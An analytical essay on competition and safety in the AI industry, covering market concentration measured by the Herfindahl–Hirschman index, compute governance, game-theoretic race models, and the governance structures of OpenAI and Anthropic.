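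Rikap and Bengt-Åke Lundvall found that Google had published 6,447 papers up to 2019, with 3,397 partner organisations, but shared ownership of only 65 of its 25,538 patents and patent applications. These figures suggest that Google kept most of the legal rights from its research, although anyone can read the published papers. They do not show that Google planned its partners' work.

AI ethics research has also embarrassed its sponsors. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-analysis systems, including Microsoft's, worked much worse for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Gebru's later exit from Google after a dispute over a paper better supports Whittaker's argument, because it shows the risk employees take when they criticise a company's main technology.

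Thompson's research group at MIT has received money from Microsoft and IBM. The funding did not prevent the group from publishing unflattering findings about industry's influence, but the main remedy it proposes is public spending on compute, which could bring Microsoft more business. A funder can influence a field by supporting people whose sincere proposals it finds acceptable, without anyone changing a result to please it. This is hard to prove in any single case, so a better test would be to compare the recommendations of company-funded and independent researchers on the same subject.

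### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*. They take each company's market share as a percentage, square it and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four companies with 25 per cent each score 2,500. If one company has 70 per cent and three have 10 per cent each, the score is 5,200, because squaring gives more weight to large shares. Under the American government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

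Synergy Research Group put the shares of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2025 at 29 per cent for Amazon, 20 per cent for Microsoft and 13 per cent for Google. The squares of these shares add up to 1,410. If no other company had more than 4 per cent, the rest of the market could add at most about 150 points, for a total between 1,410 and 1,560, which is below the threshold for high concentration. A merger of Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses would add 2 × 20 × 13 = 520 points and push the market above that threshold.

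Most estimates from 2024 and 2025 gave Nvidia at least 80 per cent of sales of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that perform most of the computation in training. That share alone contributes 6,400 points. Such estimates often leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Counting them lowers Nvidia's share, but even at 60 per cent Nvidia would contribute 3,600 points, twice the threshold.

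The index depends on how one defines the market. The cloud figures include companies that store payroll records as well as developers that train large models. A developer that needs a hundred thousand of the newest chips in one place has far fewer suppliers to choose from than the overall market shares suggest. The index also ignores partial ownership. Suppose four AI developers each have a quarter of the market, for a score of 2,500. If one of them owns 27 per cent of another, the score does not change, although the owner now loses less when customers switch to that rival. Treating the two as one company would raise the score to 3,750. The right figure lies somewhere between 2,500 and 3,750, so the terms of partnerships matter as well as market shares.

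### Start-ups, falling prices and open models

The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is the clearest evidence against the critics' 2023 account. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from these two companies and Google. Microsoft and Amazon had far more money and data centres, yet both used models from the start-ups they had funded. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has sold itself to a backer. The barnacle image wrongly implied that companies renting computing power would remain minor.

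Prices have also fallen quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost $7.70 in a year and 59 cents in two. A monopolist would normally try to keep more of these savings. Chips improve much more slowly, so better methods must account for much of the fall. This is hard to reconcile with Whittaker's emphasis on resources over techniques, at least for recent years.

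Open-weight models are close behind the leading closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A company that raises its prices sharply can therefore expect many customers to switch to something nearly as good. But the leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so their internal lead is larger.

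The AI Now Institute anticipated much of this in 2025. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that January, AI Now argued that cheaper models would not weaken the cloud companies, because people would use AI more. For example, if the price of an answer falls 13-fold and people ask for 20 times as many answers, total spending rises by 54 per cent. AI Now also argued that power would move to distribution, meaning control of the products through which people encounter AI. On the day Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 per cent because of DeepSeek's success, shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

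This reply makes the theory harder to test, because AI Now expects the cloud companies to gain whether computing is scarce or plentiful. The theory could still prove wrong if large customers run open-weight models on their own hardware, or if competition between cloud companies reduces their profits even as usage grows.

The critique of concentration is weakest for models. Training the best ones is still too expensive for nearly everyone, but several companies compete to sell them, and cheap substitutes appear within months.

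The evidence on competition in cloud services is mixed. OpenAI obtained better terms from Microsoft once it could deal with Amazon, which suggests real competition for large customers. But smaller developers have less to offer, and moving between clouds is costly. New suppliers may also depend on old ones. AI Now notes that CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI, relied heavily on Microsoft as a customer.

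The critique of concentration is strongest for chips, where Nvidia has most of the market. The cloud companies are trying to reduce their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips with help from partners such as Anthropic, which works with Amazon on Amazon's Trainium chips. If they succeed, Nvidia will lose power, but much of it will go to companies that already own the data centres.

On *distribution*, the critics are right that Google can put its AI in front of everyone who uses its search engine, and Microsoft can add its assistant to office software that businesses already buy. An American court found in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. But ChatGPT became popular without a search engine, phone or office suite behind it. OpenAI nevertheless offered to buy Google's Chrome browser when the government asked the court to force a sale, so it evidently thought owning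 a route to customers would help.

### Few suppliers as a means of oversight

Safety researchers have studied the same concentration for a different reason. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, proposes that governments use compute to oversee advanced AI, an approach called *compute governance*. Two of the colleagues, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, also worked with Amanda Askell on the 2019 paper about competition and testing.

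Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide. A supplier can refuse to sell chips, whereas nobody can take back an idea once it has spread. Chips and calculations can be counted. Finally, very few companies make the necessary equipment. Nvidia designs most of the chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs to produce them.

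Governments could use these features in three ways. They could require reports on large training runs to learn who is building what. They could influence who gets compute, for example by subsidising universities or safety research. And they could enforce rules by having suppliers refuse service to developers that break them.

GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on Microsoft's machines, shows how the two analyses differ. Critics object that this arrangement gave Microsoft power over a smaller company and early access to its work. For researchers in compute governance, it meant that a regulator could have learned about the training run, and perhaps stopped it, by approaching one supplier. Once OpenAI uses several clouds, the critics' objection is somewhat weaker, but a regulator has to approach more suppliers. Unless those suppliers share their records, a developer could split its work among them to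 stay below the reporting threshold at each.

Both arguments weaken as AI becomes cheaper and more open. Suppose a government requires a report on any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below the threshold. The government could lower the threshold, but it would then have to monitor many more developers. Controls on training also cannot recall an open-weight model once a company has published it. Compute governance is therefore better suited to monitoring the first developers to reach a new capability than to keeping that capability from everyone else.

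Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed controls could invade privacy, slow useful work and centralise power. They suggest limiting controls to the largest uses of compute and excluding ordinary computing. Critics also object that a government may not be willing to use its leverage against companies it regards as national champions. The public would then suffer the harms of concentration without getting the oversight. Compute governance does not require a small number of AI developers. The claim that fewer developers would lower the risk is a separate argument about competition between them.

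Antitrust and oversight would conflict most directly if breaking up a company removed the point where regulators could monitor the industry. Much of this conflict is avoidable for chips, because the critics' complaints about high prices and privileged access mainly concern Nvidia and the cloud companies, while a regulator could count advanced chips where TSMC makes them. If three companies replaced Nvidia and all used TSMC to make their chips, customers would have more choice and the regulator would still deal with one main manufacturer.

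## The race between AI developers as a problem of incentives

Many safety researchers expect a race between several AI developers to be more dangerous than development by one or two. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, gives the best-known mathematical argument for this. The report predates OpenAI and Anthropic, so the competitors in its model are just "teams".

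### The 2013 model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

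The larger µ is, the more ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, ability can vary by ten points, while a team gains at most one point by dropping every precaution. If µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions always beats a team that takes all of them.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

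Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same choice, and the solution is a level of safety that each would keep as long as the others kept it, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. At that level, each team wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets e more than it would from a rival's success. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain is therefore εse/µ and the loss is ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety when the two are equal:

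se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

This solution applies when µ is less than en, and the chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). When µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses total safety and the chance of disaster is zero. With µ = 1, the model gives these risks:

| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

The teams make themselves worse off by racing. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5 if both chose total safety, but the race leaves each with 0.25. Neither team can improve its position by returning to total safety alone, because it would then win only one time in eight and its payoff would fall to 0.125.

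A lone team does best with total safety, because its payoff is the probability that its AI works. This conclusion follows from the payoff formula, which assumes that a team can take a win from a rival. The conclusion also assumes that any team willing to go slowly can achieve total safety. If nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe, a lone developer could still cause a disaster.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it if each team knows its own capability and not its rivals'. In that case only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When ability matters more (µ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. When ability matters less (µ = 1) and enmity is the same, the risk rises from 56 per cent with two teams to 72 per cent with five.

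Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless recommend encouraging teams to merge, because dividing teams would help only in very specific situations. They also recommend reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries. In the no-information case, risk depends on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n), so halving either one helps equally. A merger of leading AI companies would have to satisfy competition law. It would also create the kind of concentrated power that political-economy critics oppose, and the model does not account for that drawback.

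### Why ordinary incentives may be too weak

Other industries also reward speed, but in most of them customers, courts and regulators punish unsafe products. Askell and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2019 that all three pressures are weaker for AI.

Customers reward safety only if they can recognise it. A hospital cannot check whether a neural network is safe, just as an airline passenger cannot check the software that flies the plane. The hospital could wait to see which products cause accidents, but this is a poor method if the first accident might be catastrophic. Developers may also misjudge the risks of their own systems.

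Liability law works best when a victim can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay for it. Nobody can easily sue over a general loss of trust in what people read online. Very large disasters create a different problem because a company cannot lose more than it has. A company worth $10 billion loses the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one.

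Regulators usually know less about AI systems than the companies that build them. Companies can also move abroad, so countries may compete for them by loosening their rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Companies could still solve the problem among themselves if each expected the others to be careful. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make this more likely, and an example with invented payoffs shows how they work. Two companies each decide whether to test a product fully or cut the testing short. If both test fully, each gets 10. If both cut testing short, each gets 4. If only one tests fully, it gets 0 and its rival gets 8. If a company thinks its rival will test fully with probability p, it can expect 10p from testing fully and 8p + 4(1 − p) from cutting testing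 short. Testing fully is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes.

| Factor | Change in the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company becomes more confident that its rival will test | 67%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Both testing is worth 12 instead of 10 | 50% |
| Low exposure | Testing alone is worth 2 instead of 0 | 50% |
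| Low advantage | Cutting alone is worth 6 instead of 8 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Both cutting is worth 2 instead of 4 | 50% |

If cutting alone were worth 12, no amount of trust would be enough, and a fine or similar penalty would have to change the payoffs.

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies based on these factors. Companies and researchers should correct false beliefs about AI development, such as the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. Companies should work together on shared problems, including safety research. They should also open more of their work to outside scrutiny, so that each can check whether the others keep their word. Finally, governments, customers and the industry should reward high standards or punish low ones. A later paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), develops the second strategy.

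The history of self-regulation suggests that the fourth strategy matters most. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear scheme may work better because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties.

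### Do AI companies want a safer outcome?

The case for cooperation rests on Askell and colleagues' belief that many companies would prefer everyone to be more careful. Some executives have since said they would. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two of them from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

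An executive risks very little by making such statements, and the companies went on building, but that does not prove the statements were insincere. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, when there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

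A better test is how companies respond to a proposed rule that would also bind their rivals. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) contrasts Sam Altman's testimony to Congress, in which he called regulation "essential", with his lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. California's bill SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to document and review their most advanced models, and much of the industry fought it. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. The governor vetoed the bill. If most developers had felt trapped in a race, more of them should have welcomed it, though a company may want a common rule and still dislike a particular bill.

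The testing example shows how treating companies as driven only by profit "can be self-fulfilling", as Askell and colleagues warn. A company that gives its rival a 70 per cent chance of testing fully will test fully too. If it then reads that AI companies care only about money, and lowers its estimate to 60 per cent, it will cut its testing. Its rival now has a good reason to do the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh derive an extreme version of this result, in which each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, so both keep going until disaster strikes, even if both are rational and would otherwise have stopped together.

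*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for seeing the race as a problem of incentives. Participants in a simplified AI race responded to what their opponents had done earlier, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. However, the players were individuals, without the lawyers, boards and reputations that might restrain a company.

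The warning about self-fulfilling descriptions also applies to political-economy critics, since they explain companies' behavior by how they make money. But the warning does not justify assuming better motives than the evidence supports. A company that trusts a ruthless rival ends up testing alone, which is the worst outcome in the example.

### What the 2013 model leaves out

The teams in the 2013 model have no investors who need a return, no employees who might refuse to work on a reckless project, no customers and no government. The model also takes the prize and the enmity between teams as given, whereas political-economy critics would want to explain both. A company that has promised its investors a dominant position loses a great deal by coming second, though it loses less if it owns part of the rival that overtakes it. Google, for example, owns shares in Anthropic and would recover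 some of its losses if Anthropic overtook it.

This objection matters because risk in the model depends on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n), so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. Anyone who uses the model to argue for fewer developers therefore has an equally strong reason to ask what makes second place so unattractive, and ownership and finance explain much of this.

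The prize may also be smaller than the model implies. A Lawfare article criticises the idea of an AI race that a country must win at all costs. It argues that the competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy what the leader has learned, and that AI products have few of the network effects that help a first mover keep its market. Askell and colleagues accept much of this. They note that latecomers often do better than pioneers, and say their analysis covers more pessimistic cases in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

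A more hostile objection is that companies talk about a race because it benefits them. The AI Now Institute says AI companies constantly claim that AGI is close as part of their "sales pitch for investment". Since the mid-2010s, mostly people with a stake in the industry have invoked a race with China, including to argue against an American data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. The institute adds that warnings about human extinction have a similar effect because they make the companies' products seem extremely powerful.

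Companies' use of the race as a sales pitch shows that they are not just victims of competitive pressure, though the race may still be real. If talk of a race brings in more money and keeps regulators away, it increases the pressure that companies then cite as a reason to hurry. It is much harder to establish how much the safety field's own warnings have added to that pressure.

Armstrong and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their model is too simple. They list several refinements they left out, such as varying levels of enmity between teams, and reply that the simple version still yields useful insights. Having few parts lets the model isolate one mechanism, by which a race can produce a disaster that nobody wants without anyone being greedy or stupid. This defence works well for the mechanism but less well for the advice to merge, because whether a merger helps depends on things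 outside the model, such as what the merged company would do with its power.

### Adding a regulator and downstream firms

Later models include some of the missing actors. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it, for example into a medical screening tool. Both can invest in safety, which gets more expensive as each adds more. The developer moves first. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm's stage of the work.

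In the simplest version, the specialist finishes the product at a safety level of β and the product earns β in revenue. A firm that adds an amount x of safety pays x². If the firms split the revenue equally, the results are:

| | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
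| Final product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and final product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A weak rule that applies only to the specialist makes the product slightly less safe than no rule. The developer knows that the law will force the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, so it stops investing and leaves all the investment to the specialist, which earns almost no profit. With suitable rules for both, safety doubles and each firm earns a third more. Each firm would have liked the other to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other's promise to do so. Laufer and colleagues describe such regulation as a commitment device and suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

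With these new actors included, a government can no longer consider only the number of developers. It also has to consider which firms in the supply chain it regulates and how strictly. But this model leaves out rival developers and people who are harmed without being customers, so it supplements rather than replaces the 2013 model.

Competition for customers can also make AI safer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build on one provider's model compete partly by making their products safer, although competition also reduces the profits that fund this work. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that firms may release AI too early in order to be first, or wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience. Competition is most likely to help where customers can recognise safety and will pay for it. Askell and colleagues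 think these conditions often do not hold for AI.

### Adding time

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once. Surprisingly, this makes teams more dangerous as they learn more about capabilities. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent when each team learns its own capability. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

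Information can have the opposite effect when companies can respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms race if the risk of disaster is low, but hold back if it is high, because a disaster would end their profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems, since one could build up a lead before its rival could react. Real companies revise their plans constantly, so this result is the better guide to policy, and it supports Askell and colleagues' call for more openness.

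Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why companies race: they want to win the commercial prize, and they ignore the part of the risk that falls on their rivals. In the main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power they devote to making models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Removing the contest for the prize, while companies still ignored the risk to one another, would eliminate more than 90 per cent of this difference in risk. That share falls to 69 per cent if the risk at full speed is only 25 per cent, and it is also smaller if companies' disregard for the risk to one another is removed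 before the contest.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the assumed pace, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison between the two causes is more useful, and it supports the critics' interest in who gets the prize. It also suggests an alternative to mergers, which is for every company to publish its discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, open releases come too late and contain too little to have this effect.

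In September 2026, the chip designer Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise to accept safety controls and audits that has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still make the systems safer at any given speed. But in the main example, even a rule that made every company use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, instead of 5 per cent, would only reduce the risk from 75 to 54 per cent.

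### Has competition weakened safety work?

The clearest evidence of shorter testing concerns OpenAI. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, as OpenAI tried to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. One tester called this "reckless".

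Competition may explain only part of the reduction. GPT-4 was a large advance, and a model that improves only slightly on its predecessor may need less testing. Automated tests also save time. But neither point resolves the tester's complaint that OpenAI should have become more cautious as its models grew more powerful.

Companies have also changed their written commitments. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This could reflect a new judgement about the danger rather than pressure from rivals. But in the same update, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. This makes the race to the bottom part of company policy, since one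 developer's lower standards would permit another to lower its own. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

Some developments point the other way. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are working more with outside evaluators, though people question the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release. Hassabis had proposed one in July, modelled on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body would help the companies check on each other, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*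 found little evidence on whether voluntary measures work over the long term.

Governments can also slow a release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess what it could do. The public got access on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. In Askell and colleagues' terms, a company is less exposed when its rivals have to wait as well. But the government dealt with one company at a time, so each could still fall behind its rivals while it waited.

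## Company structures meant to put mission before profit

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected investors and competition to tempt them, so they wrote limits into their companies' legal structures in advance. The AI safety field's analysis, which blames bad incentives, implies that a company can bind itself this way while the temptation is still small. The political-economy analysis, which blames dependence on capital, implies that the limits will last only until they keep the company from raising money it needs.

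### OpenAI's profit cap and its promise to stop competing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and cannot pay out profits. This made it hard to raise billions of dollars for computing. In 2019 it created a subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money but capped their earnings. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million stake, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said later investors would have lower caps, but the Future of Life Institute (2026), which rates AI companies' safety practices, found the size of the cap "not transparent". A cap that high barely changes an investor's incentives, because someone hoping to make ten times their money has the same reason to want a fast launch with or without it.

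OpenAI's 2018 charter also commits it to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, such a step would remove one team and probably reduce enmity. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and no outsider can enforce the promise.

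### Anthropic's public benefit corporation and trust

A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

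The directors of a public benefit corporation decide how to weigh profit against its mission, and members of the public cannot sue over their decisions. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue, and in an unlisted company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls AI companies' use of this legal form "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing". The form does protect directors who give up some profit for the mission from shareholders who object, but it does little to require that they give any up.

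The choice of directors therefore matters more than the interests the law requires them to balance. Anthropic gave much of this choice to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust owns a special class of stock that pays nothing but elects directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this power would grow over time and as the company raised money. By 2026 it covered four of the seven board seats. In principle, the trustees could install directors willing to dismiss a chief executive who insisted on releasing a dangerous model.

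Shareholders can override the trust, however. A large enough majority can amend it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many safety researchers write, drew attention to this weakness. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter see the override partly as a strength. According to Governance Intelligence's summary of their paper, it lowers the risk that directors who answer to nobody will severely harm investors, but it also makes those directors less effective at protecting safety.

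Outsiders could not check how the override worked. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) noted in October 2026 that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a related voting agreement. The trust had also left one of its four board seats empty since May. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could generally break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

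### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues work out how much of any enormous profits an AI company should promise in advance to give away. They measure profits as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and suggest rates that rise in bands, like income tax rates.

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this band that the company gives away |
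|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). In total, it owes $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

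The promise has a low expected cost because such profits are so unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues put that cost at about $649 million in today's terms, assuming the company has a 1 per cent chance of reaching this level and would then pay the same amount every year. That is about 60 per cent more than the most generous American company gave away in cash in 2015. They argue that the low expected cost also makes the clause lawful, since courts judge a corporate gift by what managers could expect when they agreed to it.

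A windfall clause cannot restrain companies today because it costs them almost nothing yet. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $120 billion. If the windfall did arrive, a company that had signed up to an expected cost of $649 million would face a bill of $488 billion a year, and it would have the money to hire lawyers to look for a way out. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that evasion is a danger and that taxing the windfall might be better, but point out that a voluntary clause needs only the companies' agreement and could send money to other countries.

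### Altman's dismissal and OpenAI's restructuring

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not need any investor's permission. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

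The evidence does not fully support the common description of these five days as capital defeating a safety mission. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety. The new board had an interest in that conclusion, but the old one had not publicly named a safety dispute either. The events do show that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff can follow him to the company's main supplier. Both analyses explain part of this, since the employees had a financial incentive to bring Altman back and OpenAI depended on Microsoft.

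The restructuring that followed is better evidence about the influence of money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and free it from the nonprofit's control. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders said the change was necessary to secure more investment. The Japanese investor SoftBank could reduce its contribution to a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, to intervene.

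OpenAI got the uncapped returns it wanted for its investors, who have held ordinary shares since October 2025. But the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors, and it received about 26 per cent of the shares. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the two attorneys general, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security.

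The profit cap, which would have cost investors money directly, disappeared before OpenAI had made an annual profit, much as the critics would predict. The nonprofit's control survived because public officials had the legal power to defend it. This fits Askell and colleagues' view that self-regulation works better when a government regulator backs it. Fortune (2026) reports a warning that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to list on the stock market at a reasonable price.

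Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, concludes from changes to OpenAI's mission statement that the company now ranks profit above safety. In The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, he observes that OpenAI removed its commitment to safety and its promise to be "unconstrained" by the need to make money for investors. But the new statement, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, closely follows the wording of the 2018 charter, so the loss of the profit cap is stronger evidence for his conclusion than the edited statement.

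### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made its most important safety promise in the responsible scaling policy it published in 2023, not in its legal structure. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, explains in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that Anthropic had promised to stop building its systems if they became more capable than it could control. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

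Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had given in to the market. The website Attack of the Fanboy reports that he called the decision a pragmatic response to new realities, and that he had hoped in 2023 that rivals would adopt similar policies. The same month, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of about $380 billion.

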